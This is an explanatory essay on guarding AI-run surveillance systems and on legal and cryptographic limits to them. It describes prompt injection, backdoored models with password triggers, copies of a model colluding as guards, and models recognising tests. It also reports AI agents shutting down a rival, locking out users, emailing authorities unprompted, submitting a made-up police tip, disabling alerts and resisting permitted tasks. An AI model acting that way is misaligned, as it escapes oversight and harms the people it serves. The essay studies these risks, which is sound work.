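A machine has no personal motive to spy on a former girlfriend or steal a watch. If it sorts a million files and shows officials a thousand, they never see the other 999,000. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that sifting by computer protects privacy in this way, since the computer itself is not a sentient being. Operators can also log everything the machine does, test it on invented files, and read the rules they have given it.

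Those rules only partly determine a language model's behaviour. The rest depends on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read like a rulebook. Nobody can bribe a model, but people can trick one by hiding instructions in the text it reads. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A smuggler could try the same thing in an e-mail.

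An automated filter can also be off without anyone noticing, because from the outside it looks much like a filter that has found nothing. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

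The larger problem is who controls the machine's instructions. Replacing a thousand clerks with a machine is a good defence against staff who might look up a neighbour, but it offers little protection against the few people who can change its instructions. They can search for every critic of the government at once, while a dishonest clerk can search for only one person at a time.

### Who guards the guards

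Someone has to check the machine, but if every checker needs another checker, the chain never ends. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He borrowed the title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards couldn't be trusted either.

Hurwicz replied that the chain can end, even if many of the guards are selfish. A rule holds as long as breaking it is less attractive than keeping it. He described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the corrupt staff arrested. The officials had reason to do this even if they were no more virtuous than anyone else, because it helped their careers and protected them from blame.

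Voters can similarly end the chain by voting out supervisors who tolerate corruption, if they can vote freely. Some rules need no guard, such as the one enforced by spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Hurwicz also believed in "intervenors", his word for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others.

Hurwicz also described a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so there is no need for a fourth guard. He added that this works only if being watched makes a guard honest. The circle fails if the three guards agree to split the treasure.

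An operator could fill all three guard posts with copies of one model. The copies would be cheap and could check one another's work as fast as they did it. If each guard misses one abuse in ten, how often all three miss the same abuse depends on whether they have the same faults.

| Number of guards | Unrelated faults | Half of the failures shared | Identical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
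| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

In the third column, half of each guard's failures come from a cause that makes every guard fail at once, so adding guards after the second helps very little. Even models from different companies share many faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

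Using several copies of the same AI system can help catch mistakes caused by what one copy happens to read. If a smuggler's hidden instruction fools the copy that reads the e-mail, a second copy that sees only the first one's conclusions and the bank records may still notice the error. But a fault from training is present in every copy. If that fault is a harmful aim, the copies can cooperate without bribes or secret meetings, because each is already working towards the same end.

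Careers and elections are also poor guides to disciplining machines. The officials behaved well because they wanted promotion. An operator can threaten to replace a model, but the threat works only if the model tries to keep itself running, which is an aim its operators probably didn't intend. Of the routes out of the regress, the intervenor fits a machine best, since a well-aligned model would be a guard whose own standards rule out corruption, but someone would still have to establish that the model is well aligned.

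Using rival models might avoid the shared faults, but it could cause other problems. In one of Anthropic's tests, several AI agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and the company's Mythos 5 model shut down a competitor, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. A model that can do the same to the model monitoring it can escape oversight.

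### Hidden loyalties

One danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is a hidden loyalty, where a system is built to secretly favour one person or group. Intelligence agencies have done something similar with simpler machines. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over the years. The agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The rigged machines still scrambled and unscrambled text correctly, so checking that they did would not have revealed the rigging.

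A surveillance system could be loyal to someone solely by failing to report things. It might flag everyone's suspicious payments except those of a minister's friends. No innocent person would be accused, so nobody would complain, and the logs would show only that the system had found nothing in some files.

Testers who suspected the minister could submit identical payments under different names and compare the results. This test would work if they guessed the right names and the loyalty depended on names alone. A cleverer designer could make the loyalty depend on a password that the minister's friends would put in the reference line of a bank transfer. A password of 12 random letters has about 95 quadrillion possibilities. Testers who tried a million every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

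Researchers have built systems with hidden triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a classifier can hide a trigger in it that no practical test of its answers will find.

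Inspectors do better when they can see inside the model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model as an ordinary customer would, failed.

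That exercise was easier for the inspectors than a real case would be. They knew there was something to find, and the model's developer wanted them to have accurate records. A developer who had planted a loyalty on purpose could give inspectors falsified training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models as low, but a company's leaders are among the people best placed to engineer it, so outsiders can't rely much on the company's assessment.

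### How far developers can check a model's aims

A model can also have aims that nobody deliberately gave it. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model that aims to help people and one that aims only to get high scores may behave identically until helping people and scoring well require different actions.

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed attempts to show that its models are safe in this respect. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that their known faults should do little harm. It also argues that severe unknown faults affecting most of a model's behaviour are very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from other unknown faults.

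METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

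Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had already reached similar verdicts twice that year. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but it found several steps in the argument weak and relied partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk of AI automating research and again accepted the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

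This is worse for a national monitor than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, its safety is no reason to trust a stronger one. The monitor would also start with much of what a misaligned model would otherwise have to obtain, such as access to everyone's messages and a way to send the police to someone's door.

OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own methods. Its *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known faults, observation of models doing real work, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Fixed tests cover only faults that someone has thought of, and observation can miss rare ones. Suppose a monitor makes one decision a day about each of 340 million people, and its developers have tested a million such decisions without finding a harmful one. They can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful decisions is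 below about three in a million, which could still mean a thousand a day.

Even that figure holds only if the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Some models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than researchers can tell, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Tests can also understate how well a model behaves. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the results are useful for choosing between models but much less useful for deciding whether the best one is safe enough.

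None of this shows that today's models have harmful aims. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### When the machine calls the police

A machine might also do harm by trying to do good. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. In some tests, Anthropic gave the model access to a simulated company's files and e-mail, told it to act boldly or take initiative, and let it discover serious wrongdoing. The model often responded by locking users out of computer systems or e-mailing journalists and the authorities. In one example, it told the American drug regulator that a company planned to falsify clinical trial safety data.

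No real e-mail went out, and ordinary users rarely give a model such wide access along with such instructions. The system card said that earlier models had done the same thing less readily. It said such action might be right in principle, but warned that the model could make a terrible mistake if given incomplete or misleading information.

A later incident involved a real police force. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come across a web page about an unsolved murder during an evaluation, made up a tip and submitted it through the page's form. The model had been told to create and carry out examples of using websites. Its instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The message ended up in a spam folder.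 The model apparently wasn't trying to solve the murder, but the police couldn't easily have known that.

Developers' published rules now tell models not to report people on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be acceptable in principle once the model has exhausted other options. For now, it asks Claude to basically rule this out because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from machines. Claude may still object or refuse to continue. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec listed acting as an enforcer of law or morality among the goals that a model must not adopt by itself.

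A company can still report its users to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its systems send human reviewers conversations about plans to hurt others, and that the reviewers may tell the police if the threat is serious and imminent. In June 2025, its automated checks had flagged a Canadian user's conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, decided the case didn't meet the company's standard, and closed the account. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

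The Tumbler Ridge case is a better argument for changing the standard that the human reviewers applied than for letting a machine call the police itself. Nobody knows how many users with similar conversations never hurt anyone, and because such killings are so rare, most of the machine's reports would probably be false alarms.

### Obedience or judgement

A monitor that only obeys is easier to predict, and it leaves responsibility with the people who give it orders. But it can misunderstand those orders. OpenAI describes an AI agent whose user told it not to send messages on the workplace chat service Slack. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. An obedient monitor would also list a journalist's sources for a vindictive minister as readily as it would carry out a court order.

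A monitor with its own judgement might refuse some orders. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed. If this worked, it would restore some of the protection that is lost when machines replace clerks and soldiers. But it would also make the system harder to predict. Mythos 5 sometimes resisted or tried to renegotiate tasks that its users were allowed to give it. According to ITmedia, Anthropic says that a model's behaviour becomes harder to predict as it relies more on context-dependent judgement.

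Suppose that a minister orders the monitor to open an opponent's file, and the monitor concludes that the order is illegal.

| What the monitor does | If the order is illegal | If the order is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | The abuse goes ahead | The investigation goes ahead |
| Refuses openly | The minister has to find another way | A person has to do the work, later |
| Tells outsiders | The public may learn of the abuse | A secret investigation is exposed, perhaps along with an innocent person's file |

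Refusing openly does the least damage when the monitor is wrong, because someone else can still carry out a lawful order. When the monitor is right, refusing at least slows the minister down. Nobody can yet verify a model's aims well, so the case for letting it refuse is much stronger than the case for letting it act alone. This advantage shrinks as fewer people remain who could do the work by hand, because a mistaken refusal could then stop all lawful investigations at once.

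The refusal also has to be visible. A monitor that quietly leaves a file out of its results because it disapproves of the investigation does what a monitor with a hidden loyalty would do, and its operators could not tell which one they had.

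## Ways to limit what a monitor can see and do

If nobody can verify a monitor's aims, it is safer to limit the harm it could do, whatever those aims are. Engineers can restrict what information the system gives its holder, and legislators can forbid some uses. Citizens can demand to see what the watchers are doing, or insist that no single office holds all the records.

### One answer and nothing else

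A dog trained to find explosives can walk past a hundred suitcases and sit down beside one. Its handler learns that this suitcase may contain a bomb, but nothing about the letters or medicines in the others. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the dog as an example of structured transparency, their term for a system that enforces an agreed rule about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it.

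Most ordinary ways of sharing information reveal too much. A barman who checks a driving licence to see whether a customer is old enough to drink also sees her address. An auditor who checks whether officials misused private files has to read the files, so somebody then has to watch the auditor. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can deal with both problems. A digital licence could prove that its holder is over 18 and show nothing else, and software could let the auditor confirm that a search followed the rules without seeing the data. They don't think technology can fully stop people from copying information they receive.

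If a national monitor used structured transparency, its holder would receive alarms instead of records, and couldn't browse the records for something to use against a critic. That would block the first step on the path to control. But a single answer can still ruin someone if the question is bad, as when secret police ask whether a man mocks the president in private. Trask and colleagues accept this and call their tools "morally agnostic".

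The monitor's answer also has to be accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that letting a dog sniff a lawfully stopped car for drugs is not a search, because the dog reveals only things that nobody has a right to possess. Justice David Souter objected that real dogs make mistakes, which lead police to open innocent people's boots. In a survey of 187 law students described by HuffPost, fewer than half thought police should need a warrant or reasonable suspicion to use a dog that was never wrong, but two thirds wanted a warrant for a dog with a 10 per cent false-alert rate. Most alarms from a machine looking for terrorists would be false, and each would give officials a reason to open somebody's files.

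### Matching two lists without showing them

Software can do something like the dog's job with lists of names. Suppose a hotel has three guests, Anna, Ben and Carla. The police want to know whether Ben or Dmitri is staying there without telling the hotel whom they are looking for, and the hotel doesn't want to hand over its register.

The hotel and the police first agree on a public rule that turns each name into a number: Anna is 2, Ben is 5, Carla is 7 and Dmitri is 13. After every calculation, they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder. The hotel chooses a secret power, 5, and the police choose another, 3.

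1. The hotel raises its guests' numbers to the fifth power. Ben's 5 becomes 3,125, which leaves a remainder of 20. The hotel sends the three results to the police in random order.
2. The police raise those results to the third power and keep them.
3. The police raise the numbers on their own list to the third power and send them to the hotel.
4. The hotel raises these to the fifth power and returns them in the same order.
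5. The police look for numbers that appear in both sets of final results.

| Entry | Number | After the owner's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel: Anna | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Hotel: Ben | 5 | 20 | **19** |
| Hotel: Carla | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| Police: Ben | 5 | 10 | **19** |
| Police: Dmitri | 13 | 12 | 18 |

Ben's two entries both become 19 because the order of the powers doesn't matter: (5⁵)³ and (5³)⁵ are both 5¹⁵. The police learn that Ben is at the hotel and that it has two other guests, but not who they are. The hotel learns only that the police are looking for two people. With numbers this small, either side could find the other's secret power by trying every possible one, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

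The method protects the guests only if the police list is short. If the police put every resident of the country on it, they would get the whole register. A judge could prevent this by approving each entry, if the hotel's software rejected entries without the judge's digital signature, but the guests' privacy would then depend on the judge.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use a more elaborate kind of private matching to find child abuse images among the photographs that American iPhone users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Software on the phone would turn each photograph into a short code that stayed the same if someone resized the picture, and compare that code with those of known abuse images from child-protection organisations. Neither the phone's owner nor Apple would see the result for any individual photograph. Apple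 could look at the matching pictures only after an account had about 30 matches, and an employee would check them before the company reported anyone.

The threshold was meant to prevent false alarms. Apple assumed for its calculations that one harmless photograph in a million would match by mistake. Someone with 20,000 photographs would then have a 2 per cent chance of at least one false match. Among 100 million such users, that would affect two million people. Thirty false matches in one account would be so unlikely that Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

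That figure depends on the errors being mostly unrelated, but 30 nearly identical pictures of one birthday cake might all be falsely matched. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted the matching software from the iPhone and made pairs of different images with the same code. A malicious person might therefore have sent someone harmless pictures that matched. Apple said a second, secret comparison on its servers would catch such tricks.

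The more serious objection was that the system could be used to search for other material. A phone would compare codes without identifying what the banned pictures show, so it could search for an opposition leaflet as easily as for an abuse image, and it could receive a new list overnight. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, warned that month that a government could repurpose such a design by swapping the list.

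Apple answered that it would refuse any such demand and would use only codes that organisations in at least two countries had submitted. The two-country rule was a safeguard because one government could not have changed the list alone. The promise to refuse was weaker, because in 2018 Apple had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by a provincial government to comply with Chinese law.

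Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year, its head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, gave much the same reason as the critics, that scanning for one kind of material could lead to scanning for others. Giving up the plan also had a drawback. Apple sent the American clearing house 267 reports of suspected abuse material in 2023, while Google sent more than a million.

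### What European law forbids

A law can restrict the questions officials ask a monitor, which Apple's cryptography could not do. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has done this since February 2025. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article bans scoring people on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated part of their lives. It also bans predicting solely from a profile that someone will commit a crime, building a database of faces collected indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and inferring people's politics, religion or sexuality from their bodily features.

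These bans mainly block the step of judging who is a threat. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from irrelevant data such as ethnic origin. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality closely resembled this example. But the guide says the ban on predicting crime does not cover predictions about places, or about individuals committing administrative offences.

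Article 5 also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete everything if the request is rejected. They also can't make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone, which limits automated enforcement.

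The exceptions take effect only in countries that pass laws to use them, and several governments have been doing so. Sweden's police gained the power on 1 July 2026, according to F-NEWS's *Schweden schaltet die KI-Kamera scharf*, a hostile commentary predicting that the emergency rule will become routine. Italy followed in the autumn, McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. Germany's lower house approved a similar bill in the summer, but too few members were present to make the vote final, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

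The ban on live recognition doesn't stop police from searching recordings afterwards. A digital-rights campaigner quoted in TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* sees no real difference for human rights, since being identified a day later makes a protester no safer. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover biometrics and policing, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Older privacy law can fill some of the gap. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* describes how police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 faces and began investigating an innocent person. The group complained, and Austria's data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.

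The Act also does not apply to national security work, including that of intelligence services. Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two bans that the EU added on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, so they do little to limit surveillance.

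In September the EU's rights agency, FRA (2026), called for clear legal limits on identifying people at peaceful gatherings. The agency surveyed about 1,000 people at events and in public places. *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación* (Sánchez Solís, 2026) reports that about 29 per cent said knowing the technology was in use might keep them away from a demonstration. Such answers are weak evidence of what people will do, but a legal ban won't reassure protesters who can't tell whether an exception covers a camera.

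### American warrants and the searches nobody logs

Since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, American police have generally had to show a judge probable cause and specify what they want to search before demanding phone location histories, which are among the most revealing kinds of record.

In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that location histories differ from bank records and dialled phone numbers, to which the Fourth Amendment gives little or no protection. The Court left open how specific a warrant must be when it covers everyone near a certain place. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) reports a warning from Chatrie's lawyers that police could target everyone near a church or a political rally in the same way. Police may also face no penalty for breaking the rule. A trial judge found the warrant against Chatrie unlawful but allowed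 the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. The agencies can then search the collection for a particular American. A special court reviews the general procedures, but not every search. An expiry date is evidently a slow way to stop a surveillance programme. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders let the agencies continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports testimony by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection.

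In April the House of Representatives voted 235–191 to renew the law until 2029. Its bill would require FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans, and would add monthly reviews and criminal penalties for deliberate violations. The Senate voted 52–47 against taking it up. In November some senior Democrats joined the administration in urging Congress to renew the law before their party took control in January. More than two dozen civil-liberties groups asked Congress not to add a renewal to the defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The groups want agencies to be required to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages.

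FBI Director Kash Patel says existing safeguards work because more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches follow the rules. That would be a great improvement on the record in a court opinion released in 2023, which revealed more than 278,000 improper searches and described one that covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that Patel's figure leaves out the searches that matter most. According to press reports of a secret court ruling, agencies used filters to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search.

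The FBI reported about 5,500 searches for Americans in 2024, so an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 55 improper searches. If staff had run another 50,000 searches through unlogged filters, the official error rate would still be 1 per cent. Auditors can check only what the system records, which is a reason to make the software log every search automatically, in a form that the people searching can't alter.

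Agencies can also avoid warrants by buying data. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, quoted in Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), compares this to a policeman paying a landlord to let him into a tenant's flat. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to ban such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the ban. A newer bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act, would require probable cause before federal law enforcement could access Americans' private digital data. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that the bill has been in committee since April 2026.

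A ban on government purchases would still leave the data on sale to everyone else, and a later Congress could repeal the ban while brokers still held the data. Not collecting the data is safer. In November 2026, voters in several American cities limited collection by number-plate cameras made by the company Flock, either by removing the cameras or by requiring public approval for new ones.

### Cameras that point both ways

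The science-fiction writer David Brin doubts that secrecy can protect ordinary people. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. A woman walking home can check the next street, and a citizen can watch how officers treat a prisoner.

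Brin expects the first city to become a tyranny even if its police can't arrest everyone, because they would pick out the people they dislike (Brin, 2013, *Dilbert, Skynet and the latest from the transparency front*). To those who would rather rely on privacy laws, he replies that a law against official snooping works only if officials are already accountable enough to obey it, and that people can hold officials to account only if they can see what they do. The unlogged searches under Section 702 support his argument.

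Bruce Schneier replied in *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'* (2008) that letting people see the same information about each other does not make them equally powerful. A policeman who sees a driver's identity card can search databases for her name, open a file on her or put her on a watchlist. Seeing his card gives her no comparable power over him. Schneier wants governments to be more open because this narrows the gap in power, but he rejects the idea that citizens should give up their privacy in exchange.

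Brin (2015) calls Schneier's approach too either-or and points to cameras worn by police officers and carried by young people as evidence that mutual accountability is spreading. Events in 2020 support both men. In Minneapolis, the police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted the officer of murder the next year. In Belarus that summer, people filmed police beating protesters, but President Alexander Lukashenko controlled the courts and stayed in power. Filming helps block targeted repression when some institution is willing to act on the film.

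A phone camera also can't show what an officer's software is doing. *Visible Policing*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that courts and the public struggle to see how new police technology works, let alone restrict it, partly because of changes in Fourth Amendment law. Making the technology visible would require publishing contracts, error rates and search logs, but not letting a teacher's pupils, neighbours and employer see which clinic she visits, which Brin's second city might allow.

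### Keeping the records apart

Another way to limit officials is to make them ask one another for data. Austria gives each resident a different identification number in each area of government, such as tax and health. Software calculates these numbers from a secret master number in a way that can't be reversed, so an official who knows someone's tax number can't use it to look up their health records. This removes one of Clarke's conditions for joining databases, that records identify each person consistently. Anyone who wants to combine the records has to persuade another office, where somebody may refuse, as the IRS's top lawyer did.

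Keeping agencies' records separate can also make threats and crimes harder to detect. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew that two future hijackers were al-Qaeda members with links to the United States, but did not tell the FBI in time. Tax offices catch some fraud by comparing their records with those of other agencies. A sensible rule would let officials link a named suspect's records if a court permits it, but forbid them to merge everyone's.

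Such rules are easy to weaken. The EU created its fingerprint database EURODAC to handle asylum claims, but police can now search it too, according to Biometric Update's *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*. In March 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, and he didn't need a new law to issue the order. In Austria, the independent data protection authority controlled the master numbers until 2018, when a government ministry took over. Different numbers also give little protection if the files contain detailed records of people's movements, because four points from those records can be enough to pick out one person.

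### What each remedy depends on

Steering people through a search engine or a news feed takes little personal data, and these remedies do little to stop it. Article 5 bans manipulative AI, but only if it uses subliminal or deceptive techniques and is likely to cause significant harm, and moving a link down a page would rarely qualify. The remedies do more against the other steps, though most of them depend on people a later government could replace.

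| Remedy | Step it blocks | Whom people must trust | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private matching | Collecting full records | Whoever controls the list and the software | Easily, and perhaps secretly, by changing the list |
| EU ban | Judging people by their profiles; picking faces out of a crowd | Police, courts and regulators in each country | Slowly for the ban itself, which takes an EU vote; faster for national laws that use the exceptions |
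| Warrants | Collecting records on individuals without a judge's approval | Judges, and agencies that log their searches | With difficulty where the Constitution requires a warrant; easily if it can buy the same data |
| Ban on buying data | Collecting through brokers | Agencies and their auditors | By repealing the law |
| Two-way transparency | Targeted repression and repurposing in secret | Courts, journalists and voters | Easily, by keeping records secret or punishing people who film |
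| Separate databases | Joining records | Whoever holds the keys | Often by a simple order, and merged copies are hard to recall |
| Not collecting the data | Every later step that needs those records | Whoever checks that collection has stopped | Only by starting to collect again, which takes time and is easier to notice |
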